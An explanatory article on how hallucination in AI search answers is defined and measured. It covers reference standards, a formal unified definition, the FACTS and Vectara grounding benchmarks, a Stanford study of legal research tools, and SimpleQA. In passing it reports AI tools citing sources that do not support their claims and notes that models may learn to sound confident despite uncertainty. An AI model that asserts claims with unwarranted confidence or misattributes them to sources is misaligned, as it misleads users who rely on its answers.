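# How hallucination and other errors are defined and measured in AI search answers

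## How AI search answers are made and judged

An AI answer system replies to a question in generated prose, usually after retrieving web pages. The best-known example is Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears above the ordinary search results for some queries. Google also runs AI Mode, which takes harder questions and follow-ups, and chatbots such as ChatGPT can search the web before they reply. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a July 2025 Google figure of more than 2 billion users for AI Overviews alone.

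Google warns in its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes". Many people call any such mistake a hallucination, but researchers, companies, newsrooms and courts disagree about which mistakes the word covers. Much of the disagreement is about the reference standard, meaning what someone checks an answer against: the pages it cites, the data that trained the model, or the facts of the world. Two auditors can agree about every sentence in an answer and still report different error rates because they checked it against different standards.

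### From a query to a cited answer

The system first has to work out what the person wants. Google's guide for website owners uses the query "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds" to explain query fan-out, in which the model writes several related searches and runs them at the same time. These might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The person did not mention chemicals, so a system that followed only one of these searches could misread the query. AI Mode can also misread a query because it carries context from one question to the next. If someone asks it to compare cats and dogs and then asks which one lives longer, the second answer should still be about cats and dogs. But Google acknowledges in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that context can carry over between questions the user meant to keep separate. Someone who had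 just asked about vegetable beds might get advice suited to vegetables when they ask about their lawn.

The system then decides whether to answer. Google intends AI Overviews for queries where a summary adds something to the ordinary results and where its systems have high confidence in the response. As a result, they "often don't trigger", according to Google's *AI features and your website*. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending US searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got an AI Overview for 13.7% of them. The share was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest.

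The typical error at this stage is a failure of abstention, in which the system answers when it should have declined. This is more likely with data voids, which are subjects on which the web has little reliable material, so poor pages fill the results. In May 2024, after a run of bad answers, Google announced better detection of nonsensical queries in a post titled *AI Overviews*. A system can also decline to answer when it had a good answer to give, though users are less likely to notice that.

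If the system goes ahead, it retrieves pages and passes them to a language model, which writes from them instead of relying only on its training. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. Google retrieves the pages with its ordinary search index and ranking systems, but Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains AI Overviews cited were missing from the first page of results for the same query. They infer that Google picks sources for its summaries by a separate mechanism. Fan-out may explain part of the gap, because a page that ranks first for a fan-out query such as "best herbicides for lawns" may not rank well for the query the person typed. Retrieval goes wrong when the pages are out of date, irrelevant, satirical or false, and the answer can then mislead the reader even if the model summarises them accurately.

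The model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Two kinds of mistake can occur at this stage. A misreading distorts what a source says. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) gives the example of a page that lists the Eiffel Tower's height as 330 metres (1,083 ft) and an answer that gives it as 1,083 metres. A fabrication is a claim that appears in no source the system used, such as a brand of weedkiller that none of the retrieved pages mention. Brunello also describes models that stray from the question when the retrieved text is long, and models that fail to recognize that a newer retrieved report supersedes an older one.

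Finally, the answer includes links. Readers naturally take a link as evidence for the sentence beside it, so linking to a page that does not contain the claim is an error, even though the claim may be true. In November 2026, Google added a page called *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* to its documentation, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. The page covers how Google chooses links and checks answers, and what site owners can do if an answer misattributes their content. Presenting these steps in order is a simplification, because Google says its models continue to find supporting pages while they generate the response.

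The stage at which a mistake enters determines which reference standard can catch it. Checking an answer against its cited pages exposes the Eiffel Tower mistake, but misses a false claim faithfully summarized from a cited page. Checking the answer against the facts exposes both mistakes, but doesn't show whether the model or the choice of pages needs fixing. A true claim with the wrong link fails only the check against cited pages. The word "hallucination" has come to cover all these kinds of failure, largely for historical reasons.

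### How the word "hallucination" spread

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the term "hallucination" to computer vision, where it referred to inventing useful content, such as plausible detail to sharpen a coarse image.

The term "hallucination" took on a more negative meaning in machine translation. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) applied it to a narrow and rather extreme category, translations "completely untethered from the source material". *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) still treated hallucination as an extreme kind of translation fault. It studied two forms, "detached" output, which has lost its connection with the source, and "oscillatory" output, which gets stuck repeating itself. Ji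 and colleagues give an example in which a Chinese sentence meaning "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday" is translated as "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore". A reader can identify the error by comparing the translation with the source sentence, without knowing whether Michael went to the bookstore.

Hallucination is harder to define in summarisation, because a summary can stray from its source and still be factually correct. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the input document. It divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which misuse material from the document, and extrinsic ones, which add material that the document does not contain.

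To measure how common hallucinations were, researchers collected five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four written by machine and one by the BBC's own journalists. Three trained annotators marked the words in each summary that were unfaithful to the article, and a summary counted as hallucinated only if all three marked at least one word in common. Hallucinations appeared in 73.1% of the summaries from the best system, BERTS2S, and in 76.9% of those by the journalists.

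That last figure is less alarming than it looks, because the journalists' sentences were introductions to the articles and often contained true facts that the body did not repeat. Only 7.4% of their sentences misstated what the article said (an intrinsic hallucination), compared with 16.9% for BERTS2S. Annotators also checked the systems' extrinsic hallucinations against Wikipedia and Google Search and found that more than 90% were wrong. Maynez and colleagues counted true additions as hallucinations too, but considered them acceptable. For example, one system correctly added the year 2016 to a summary about a London mayoral election, though the article did not give the year.

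In their survey, Ji and colleagues kept the two labels but redefined them. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If an article reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that dates the approval to 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If an article on COVID-19 vaccines does not mention China, a summary that says China has started clinical trials contains an extrinsic one, even if the claim is true.

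The two schemes agree on most simple cases, so the change is easy to overlook. They differ on some examples from Maynez and colleagues' own paper. One machine summary called Sadiq Khan, a candidate in the article, a "former London mayor". Those words all come from the article, so the mistake is intrinsic under Maynez and colleagues' definition. But nothing in the article contradicts the claim that Khan was once mayor, so the mistake is extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition. Another summary renamed Zac Goldsmith "Nigel". That name does not appear in the article, so the mistake is extrinsic under the first scheme, but it would presumably count as a contradiction under the second. Anyone comparing rates of "extrinsic hallucination" across papers needs to know which scheme each paper used.

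Ji and colleagues also separated faithfulness, which is consistency with the source, from factuality, which is truth about the world. They treated hallucination as the opposite of faithfulness, so even a correct statement counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't support it. For example, they count a real person's correct phone number as a hallucination if the model reproduces it from its training data and it was not in the input.

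Chatbots then weakened the link between hallucination and a source document, because a chatbot answering from memory has no such document. Ji and colleagues had already noted that work on question answering tended to treat knowledge of the world as the source, and by that standard any false statement is a hallucination. Surveys such as *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) keep the older split, but the category now covers much more. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) includes logical inconsistencies, confusion about dates, departures from instructions and "ethical violations", a heading that includes defamation and inaccurate legal information. It also gives "extrinsic" a third meaning, inconsistency with training data or reality. Brunello's review lists the example of a model that is told to translate the question "What is the capital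 of France?" into Spanish and replies, in English, that the capital is Paris. The reply is true, but it is listed because it ignores the instruction.

In its broadest sense, "hallucination" means any departure from a correct output. Cossio reports a theorem that uses this sense, in which a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output for some input differs from the single correct one. The proof constructs a set of correct answers that differ from the model's output on some input, and concludes that no computable model can avoid hallucinating. The theorem concerns what models can't do in principle and doesn't estimate how often their answers on a topic such as lawns will be wrong.

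### A definition that names its reference standard

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (first published December 2025, revised June 2026), Liu, Gangal and colleagues try to bring these uses under one scheme. They give the example of a technique that reportedly "reduces hallucinations by 40%". Without knowing what the test counted as true, a reader cannot tell what fell by 40%, or whether it would fall anywhere else. They therefore ask anyone who uses the word "hallucination" to state a reference world, what the system can see of it, and a rule for conflicts between sources.

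Their formal version has these parts:

- The reference world model is W = (S, H, R). S is a set of possible states of the world, H is a set of possible interaction histories (instructions, dialogue, logs), and R is a set of rules that fix which combinations of the two are admissible. In practice W might be a document, a database or the rules of a game.
- The view function V(W, x) picks out the part of that world which is relevant to the input x and available to the model.
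- The conflict policy P determines which source wins when sources disagree.
- The truth function T(x, c), which depends on W and P, assigns each claim c one of three values: true, false or unknown.

C(y) is the set of atomic claims in an output y. An atomic claim is a single factual statement that can be checked on its own. An output y hallucinates with respect to W and P if and only if C(y) contains at least one claim c for which T(x, c) = false.

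Liu and colleagues show how this works with an invented article about a company, TechCorp. In the article, quarterly revenue is $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected, and the chief executive blames supply chains. In a model's summary, TechCorp exceeds expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion, and the chief executive praises a strong performance. The summary is easier to judge when it is split into claims. The revenue figure is true, the claim about expectations is false, and Liu and colleagues mark the praise as false too. An answer fails if it contains even one false claim, so a long answer has more chances to fail than a short one.

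The view function does not directly affect that verdict. In another of their examples, a model answering from memory names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. The model was given no document, so its view of the reference world was empty, but its answer still counts as a hallucination. The view matters more for reducing hallucinations, because retrieval gives the model access to more of the reference world.

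The case for the framework rests on examples like the one that opens the paper. A model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is a fictional character and has no real address. Liu and colleagues expect a summarisation researcher to call this a hallucination and a researcher on general question answering to disagree, even though the model sees the same passage in both cases. Splitting the reply into two atomic claims shows where their judgements differ.

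| | The passage is the reference | The real world is the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict policy | The passage overrides outside knowledge | Real-world facts override the passage |
| "Holmes is a fictional character" | Unknown | True |
| "Holmes has no real address" | False | True |
| Verdict on the reply | Hallucination | No hallucination |
| Verdict on "Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" | No hallucination | Hallucination |

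The two researchers already agree on the facts about Holmes and the model, so more of those facts would not settle their dispute. The same problem can arise in an AI answer about lawns, for example if a retrieved page says a weedkiller is legal to use, regulators have since banned it, and the answer repeats the page's claim. The claim is true if it is judged against the page, but false, and therefore a hallucination, if it is judged against current law.

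The scheme so far does what Liu and colleagues want, but it may not cover the earlier definitions as well as they suggest. It counts only false claims as hallucinations, not claims marked "unknown". In one example, a model states that Freedonia, the invented country of a Marx Brothers film, has a population of two million. Liu and colleagues mark the claim unknown because no document settles it. But Ji and colleagues define an extrinsic hallucination as a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts, so this claim would count as one.

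Statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts can still be counted as errors under a rule that the source is complete, so that whatever it omits is false. Liu and colleagues describe the TechCorp article as "complete and authoritative", which may be why they mark the chief executive's praise as false. Without such a rule, the praise would not contradict the article, since an executive can both blame supply chains and praise the company. In Maynez and colleagues' experiment, 73.1% of the best system's summaries had some hallucination, but only 16.9% had an intrinsic one. Intrinsic in their sense is not quite the same as contradicted, but the gap gives a rough idea of how much an error count can depend on whether unsupported but uncontradicted statements are included.

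Liu and colleagues do not count planning errors, in which a system understands its situation correctly but chooses badly, as hallucinations. In their example, an agent must click "Submit" on a payment page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and one to cancel. The agent hallucinates if it reports clicking a Submit button, since none exists. If it identifies both buttons correctly but cancels the payment by mistake, it has made a planning error. Their framework also excludes vague hedges such as "X is likely true," but it covers "X is 70% likely to be true" because that claim is definite enough to test.

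Liu and colleagues also want to exclude errors of incentive from hallucination, where a model may register its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident anyway. This exclusion fits poorly with their formal definition, which depends only on the claims in the output, so a confident guess that turns out false counts as a hallucination whatever produced it. They seem to accept this elsewhere in the paper, when they write that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could "still hallucinate by making overconfident statements under partial information". For someone auditing a search product from outside, the formal definition is more usable than the exclusion, because an auditor can read the answer but usually cannot inspect the model's internal state.

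The paper acknowledges that its framework does not settle how to choose the claims in an answer. The lawn answer might contain the sentence "Pull the weeds in spring, before they set seed, and the lawn will recover." That could count as one claim about recovery, or as separate claims about timing, seeding and recovery, and the error rate will depend partly on how the sentence is divided.

The other limit they admit, that open questions have no complete reference world, is more serious for search. A chess position does have one. *HalluWorld* (2026), a companion benchmark by Liu, Gangal and colleagues, provides the position, the move history and the rules with its chess questions, so a chess engine can compute whether a claim about a legal move or a capture is correct. For open questions, Liu and colleagues recommend a bounded and dated substitute, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of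 clinical guidelines. They accept that the test then measures consistency with that substitute rather than truth. An auditor also has to decide which source prevails when, for example, two respectable gardening guides disagree about when to spray. Liu and colleagues offer no general rule for this, and ask only that evaluators state the rule they used.

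## Hallucination as a claim the sources do not support

Many researchers and companies define a hallucination as a claim in an answer that the answer's sources do not support, whether or not the claim is true. An auditor who can't establish whether a claim about lawn care is true can still open the page that the answer cites and look for it there.

Google DeepMind (2024) counts an answer as accurate when it is "fully grounded in information contained in the provided document, with no hallucinations". Vectara, which sells retrieval and summary tools, runs the *Hallucination Leaderboard*, which tracks how often a large language model "introduces hallucinations when summarizing a document". Microsoft calls content that the sources do not support "ungrounded".

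The definition covers both claims that the source contradicts and claims that it never mentions. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues describe models that introduce "unsupported information or contradictions" even when given the relevant text. Liu and colleagues' definition is narrower because it leaves out claims that the source never mentions.

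### Why check the source and not the truth

The main argument for this view is practical. Brunello points out that people dispute even well-established facts, such as the Moon landing, so "the facts of the world" are hard to check an answer against. The training data is no easier to use, because small open models learn from roughly 2 to 15 trillion tokens of text, mostly scraped from the web, and nobody can list exactly what a model learned from it. A retrieved page is short, and the auditor and the model can both read it. Brunello calls checking an answer against such a text "a much simpler task".

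A reader can also repeat the check. Testing whether corn gluten meal kills weeds might take a season of trials, but it takes a minute to check whether the linked page makes that claim. Researchers who study attribution, or whether a source supports a statement, often ask whether a reader could truthfully put "According to this page" before the statement. People can agree on the answer even if they disagree about whether corn gluten meal works.

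Organisations that define hallucination this way sometimes use broader terms than their tests support. Google DeepMind describes a grounded answer as "factually accurate", and Vectara describes hallucination as generating "factually incorrect information", although its test compares summaries only with the articles they summarise.

### From an answer to a score

The full procedure has four steps, though some benchmarks combine them:

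1. **Extract the claims.** The auditor splits the answer into atomic claims and leaves out sentences that need no source, such as "Here are some tips for your lawn."
2. **Match each claim to its source.** This can mean the pages linked beside the claim or everything the system retrieved. A claim that appears on a retrieved page but carries a link to a different page passes the second kind of check and fails the first.
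3. **Label the claim.** The source supports it, contradicts it or does not contain it.
4. **Aggregate the labels.** The auditor reports the share of claims that fail, or the share of answers with at least one failure.

The reported error rate depends heavily on whether failures are counted per claim or per answer. If each claim fails independently with probability *p*, an answer with *n* claims has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of containing at least one failure. When 2% of claims fail, about 18% of ten-claim answers and about 33% of twenty-claim answers contain a failure. Real errors tend to cluster in the same answers, so the true figures would be somewhat lower.

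When answers carry links, auditors often use two measures adapted from document retrieval:

- **Citation recall** = claims that their citations fully support ÷ all claims that need support
- **Citation precision** = citations that support the claim they accompany ÷ all citations

Here is an invented answer about lawns with three claims and four citations.

| Claim | Cited page | Relevant content of the page | Support? |
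|---|---|---|---|
| Mowing at three inches shades out weed seedlings | A, a mowing guide | The same height and the same reason | Yes |
| Mowing at three inches shades out weed seedlings | B, a mower repair manual | Nothing about weeds | No |
| Dandelions regrow from root left in the soil | C, a weed guide | The same claim | Yes |
| Corn gluten meal kills established weeds | D, a product page | It acts on sprouting seeds and does not kill established weeds | No |

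Page A supports the first claim and page C supports the second, so citation recall is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. Two of the four links support their claims, so citation precision is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. The answer as a whole fails because the corn gluten claim has no support.

Neither precision nor recall is enough alone. If the company deleted the links to pages B and D, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 67%, but the answer would contain the same bad advice about corn gluten, and the reader would no longer have a link to the page that contradicts it. Recall also doesn't distinguish a claim the source contradicts from one it doesn't mention. It would still be 67% if page D did not mention established weeds, though most readers would consider a contradicted claim worse.

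The auditor also needs a rule for claims that draw on several pages. If one page gives the mowing height and another explains the shading, neither page alone fully supports the first claim. Auditors usually count such pages together when measuring recall, but they must still decide whether to credit each link when measuring precision.

### FACTS Grounding

The best-known large test of whether a source supports an answer is FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind introduced in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025). In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept its questions but replaced its judge models, the language models that grade the answers. Each test item combines a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that calls for a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. In one item, the user asks how window-washing robots work and what they mean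 for the people who now do the job. The item writers avoided tasks that need expert knowledge, mathematics or creative writing.

In FACTS, each judge model reads the whole response and gives it one verdict. The benchmark does not publish a label for each claim. A response is accurate only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support, so one unsupported informative claim makes it inaccurate. Because models tend to favour their own output, two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, grade each response, and the score averages their verdicts.

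If a test only checked whether the source document supports a response, a model could do well by saying very little. For example, a user might give the model a detailed report on wind energy and ask for the advantages and disadvantages. The report would support the answer "Wind is clean and renewable but has some challenges," but that answer would be useless as a summary. The judges therefore also decide whether a response addresses the request, and they count it as inaccurate if it doesn't.

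Cheng and colleagues published these scores in December 2025. The search column comes from a separate FACTS test, in which models use a web search tool to answer difficult questions with short, known answers.

| Model | Grounding | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 73.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 74.8% |

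According to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest, GPT-5.2 had the highest score on the grounding test by March 2026, at 76.17%. The developers have since released newer models, so the ranking matters less than the gap between search and grounding scores. OpenAI's o3 answered about three-quarters of the search questions correctly but stayed within its document in little more than a third of its long responses. Gemini 3 Pro scored 20 points higher than its predecessor on search but lower on grounding. Sticking to a document and finding a true answer seem to be fairly separate skills.

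The scores also depend on the judges, which make a lot of mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 responses, and their published figures imply that the human raters found 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded. GPT-5 caught 46 of the 68 ungrounded responses but wrongly failed 69 grounded ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 and wrongly failed 42. A judge that passed every response would have agreed with the human raters 79% of the time, more often than GPT-5 (72%) or Gemini (76%).

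That comparison is a little unfair, because a judge that passes every response can't find errors. Cheng and colleagues chose their judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on grounded and ungrounded responses so that the larger group doesn't dominate. But the judges' mistakes don't cancel out in the final score. On those 320 responses, the two judges together would have rated about 70% as grounded, while people rated 79% as grounded. If the same bias holds on the leaderboard, its scores are several points too low. The ranking might still be right, but a lead of two or three points is weak evidence of a real difference.

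Google and OpenAI models took the top four places on grounding, and models from the same two companies did the grading. Favouritism can't explain everything, since OpenAI's o3 did badly, but a judge from a third company would have made the result easier to trust. The first version of the test also used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara tests a narrower task, in which each model summarizes an article in at most a fifth of its original length, using only the information in it and making no inferences. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, then scores the summary. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the score runs from 0 for hallucination to 1 for factual consistency. Vectara counts any score below 0.5 as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

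In late 2025, Vectara replaced its set of 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, because the leading models had bunched together at the top of the old ranking. The new articles include a first-person piece about panic attacks and a chip manual's account of which pins control the boot sequence, and some are 32,000 tokens long. Hallucination rates rose considerably. Among models that answered at least 95% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, was at 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

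These rates apply to summaries of supplied articles and do not measure the share of false answers in a search product. A model that copied a few important sentences word for word would probably score very well. That may partly explain why a small, cheap model could come first, although Vectara's results do not establish the cause.

Gemini 3 Pro failed 13.6% of the time on Vectara's test and 31% of the time on FACTS Grounding. Both tests measure whether a response stays within its source, but FACTS requires long answers to specific questions, and one unsupported claim is enough for an answer to fail. The two tests also treat refusals differently. Suppose a model is given 100 articles, refuses to summarize the 20 hardest and hallucinates in 4 of the 80 summaries it writes. Vectara would report a hallucination rate of 5% and an answer rate of 80%. If FACTS used the same articles and counted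 the refusals as failures to address the request, 24 of the 100 responses would fail.

Vectara also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations. It keeps the articles private with good reason, since developers could otherwise train their models on the test, but outsiders therefore cannot examine the summaries behind a given rate. Tamber and colleagues, who describe the leaderboard from inside the company, acknowledge limitations in current hallucination detectors and propose another method, FaithJudge, to address them.

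### The Stanford study of legal research tools

The definition mattered in practice to lawyers. In 2023, a New York lawyer faced sanctions for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and legal publishers began to sell AI tools that they said avoided this problem. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested these claims that spring.

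The researchers wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the evaluation, so that they could not pick questions after seeing which ones made the tools fail. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers pasted each question into LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They also tested GPT-4, which had to answer without looking anything up.

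People with legal expertise graded every response by hand, first for correctness and then, if it was correct, for its citations. Magesh and colleagues illustrate their labels with the question whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Obergefell v. Hodges*.

| Hypothetical response | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
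| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucination |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No, there is no such right | Incorrect | Hallucination |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Incomplete |

The "misgrounded" label applies to answers that state the law correctly but cite a source that does not support them. The *Miranda* answer counts as a hallucination because it falsely asserts that a source supports it. The answer with no citation makes no such assertion, so Magesh and colleagues call it incomplete. In their study, "ungrounded" therefore means that a citation is missing, whereas Microsoft uses the word for the error itself.

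The results were poor for products sold on their reliability:

| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, so retrieval helped. But the last column makes Ask Practical Law AI look better than it was, because the tool, which searched only a library of articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, often gave no usable answer. Close to half of its complete responses were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which probably contributed to its higher hallucination rate.

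Many of the mistakes were misreadings of real cases. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court held. In another answer, it attributed a defendant's promise about intellectual property to a court. A lawyer has to read the case to find errors like these, so Magesh and colleagues argue that they are potentially more dangerous than invented cases, which a quick search exposes.

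Westlaw's tool also sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. Like deleting the link to page D in the lawn example, leaving out these cases makes the citations look cleaner but makes the claims most likely to be false harder to check.

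The publishers could reply that they had promised something narrower. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use "hallucination" only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, although another had defined it in a press release as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false". LexisNexis had made its promise only about linked citations, and these generally led to real documents. When it released a second version of its tool, it said that "our promise is not perfection" and repeated that the linked citations were hallucination-free.

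Magesh and colleagues object that a tool would be hallucination-free in this sense even if it responded to every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, because *Brown* exists. They also asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It gave a working link to a real case, but a different judge had decided that case, so it did not support the answer.

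Magesh and colleagues' criticism of the advertising is sound, because a lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" will reasonably expect more than working links, particularly when the seller doesn't define the term. Their argument does not show that LexisNexis's literal claim about links was false, though they mention a separate 2024 report of Lexis+ AI citing cases decided in 2025.

The percentages describe products from spring 2024 and are now out of date. LexisNexis had released the second version of its product before the researchers published their June update. The percentages also do not estimate how often the tools fail on an ordinary lawyer's questions, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult ones. They wanted to find out whether retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, and a few clear failures would have been enough to show that it had not.

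### True claims that fail and false pages that pass

The obvious objection to defining hallucination by support is that the definition counts some true claims as hallucinations and misses some false ones. If an answer correctly adds that dandelions are perennials, but none of its sources mention this, the addition counts as a hallucination. Advice to eat rocks, which an AI Overview repeated from a satirical page in 2024, does not count as one because the page supports it.

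Defenders of counting every unsupported claim as a hallucination can say that a reader has no way to tell a true addition from an invented one. Nearly all the machine-made additions that Maynez and colleagues checked in 2020 were wrong, so at the time it was reasonable to assume that an unsupported claim was false.

Support from the sources is probably a worse indicator of truth now. Cheng and colleagues also asked models factual questions that five open models had all failed to answer from memory. Without searching, Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% correctly and GPT-5 mini 16.0%. Answering a direct question differs from adding a detail to a summary, but details added by a model with a better memory should be true more often. A test of support penalises unsupported details equally, whether or not they are true.

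Whether a true claim that is missing from the sources counts as an error depends on the task. In FACTS Grounding and on Vectara's leaderboard, the model is told to use only the supplied text, so even a true addition breaks its instructions. That rule makes sense for summarising a contract or a medical record. But someone who asks a search engine about dandelions has given no such instruction, and would probably be glad to learn that they are perennials. The Stanford rule seems better for search. Under that rule, a true claim without a citation is incomplete, and only a false claim or a false statement that a source supports a claim counts as a hallucination.

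The false page is a harder problem. Defenders of this definition can reply that a test of support examines only the writing stage, which helps engineers find what to fix. In the Stanford results, poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of Westlaw's, where reasoning errors contributed to 61%. A single overall error rate would have hidden this difference. If an answer links to the false page, readers can also at least see where the advice came from.

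This is a good argument for using the test as a diagnostic tool, but a weak one for using it to certify a search product. The company that produces the answer also chooses the pages it is based on, and bad advice is just as harmful to a person who follows it when the model has copied it accurately.

In most computer science research, an answer is grounded if it follows the documents supplied, whatever their quality. Magesh and colleagues also require the documents to be the right authority for the question. In a trial run before their main evaluation, Lexis+ AI stated an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, and cited a real case that described it. The case had not been overturned, and a check that only compared the answer with the cited text could have passed the answer. The researchers counted the answer as a hallucination because the standard was no longer the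 law.

The stricter rule loses some of the appeal of the source check, because a reader needs legal training to know that a real case describes a legal standard that no longer applies. Even with written criteria, a fourth person who independently labelled 48 of the responses agreed with the original labels 85.4% of the time. An auditor of answers about lawn care could similarly require current pages from competent gardeners, but would then have to decide which gardeners to believe.

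## Hallucination as a false statement about the world

On this view, a false claim is a hallucination whatever the cited page says. Someone who asks how to get rid of dandelions wants a method that works, and a link to a page containing the same mistake as the answer does not help them.

Defining a hallucination as a false statement about the world is probably closest to everyday usage. According to *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a commentary on an OpenAI release, teams that say "hallucinations" usually mean "it was wrong". Ji and colleagues called the property being tested factuality. VentureBeat reported that Google's FACTS team calls it "world knowledge factuality", whether the facts come from memory or the web.

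An auditor can also test whether an answer is true when it has no sources, and so can compare how a chatbot without search and a search product answer the same question. But the auditor has to know the right answer, so researchers either limit themselves to questions with settled answers or have a grader look up every claim.

### SimpleQA

OpenAI's SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short questions, such as which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* (KVOS-TV). Human annotators wrote the questions, and each one needed a single indisputable answer that would not change over time and a web page to support it (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Annotators could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, for example, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both correct. They had to ask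 which city or which company.

A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first one's answer, and the researchers dropped the question if the two disagreed. To make the questions hard, the researchers also had annotators try each one on four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and keep it only if at least one model got it wrong. SimpleQA therefore measures error rates on questions that models tend to fail.

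A judge model compares each response with the reference answer and gives it one of three grades. Wei and colleagues illustrate the grades with the question of which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst.

| Response | Grade |
|---|---|
| Wout Weghorst | Correct |
| Virgil van Dijk | Incorrect |
| Weghorst, and perhaps van Dijk too, though I'm not sure | Incorrect |
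| I don't know | Not attempted |

Because a response can be graded "not attempted," the model with the most correct answers may not have the fewest wrong ones. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 28.9% correctly, but it left 35.0% unanswered and got 36.1% wrong.

Wei and colleagues combine the grades in an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. GPT-4o scores 38.4 and Claude scores 35.0. They also describe an alternative that subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer and so rewards abstention.

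The researchers gave 1,000 of the questions to a third annotator and examined the disagreements to find out how often the answer key was wrong. They estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. Some had two right answers, such as the question of which year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at a Vancouver exhibition, since it was shown in both 2014 and 2015. This hardly matters when the best model gets 43% right, but it could easily make it hard to tell which of two models is better when both score above 95%.

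### Why Google made SimpleQA Verified

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) report more serious problems. They found that 119 of the questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. They blame this on badly designed incentives for the annotators. A third of the answers were dates, so a model that is poor at recalling dates would score lower than it should. The researchers cut the set to 1,000 questions.

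| Reason for removing questions | Number removed |
|---|---|
| Another question used the same source page | 1,231 |
| Another question was very similar | 431 |
| The publisher restricts AI companies' use of its pages | 809 |
| The topic or type of answer was over-represented | 637 |
| The question was ambiguous or its sources conflicted | 145 |
| The leading models all answered correctly | 73 |

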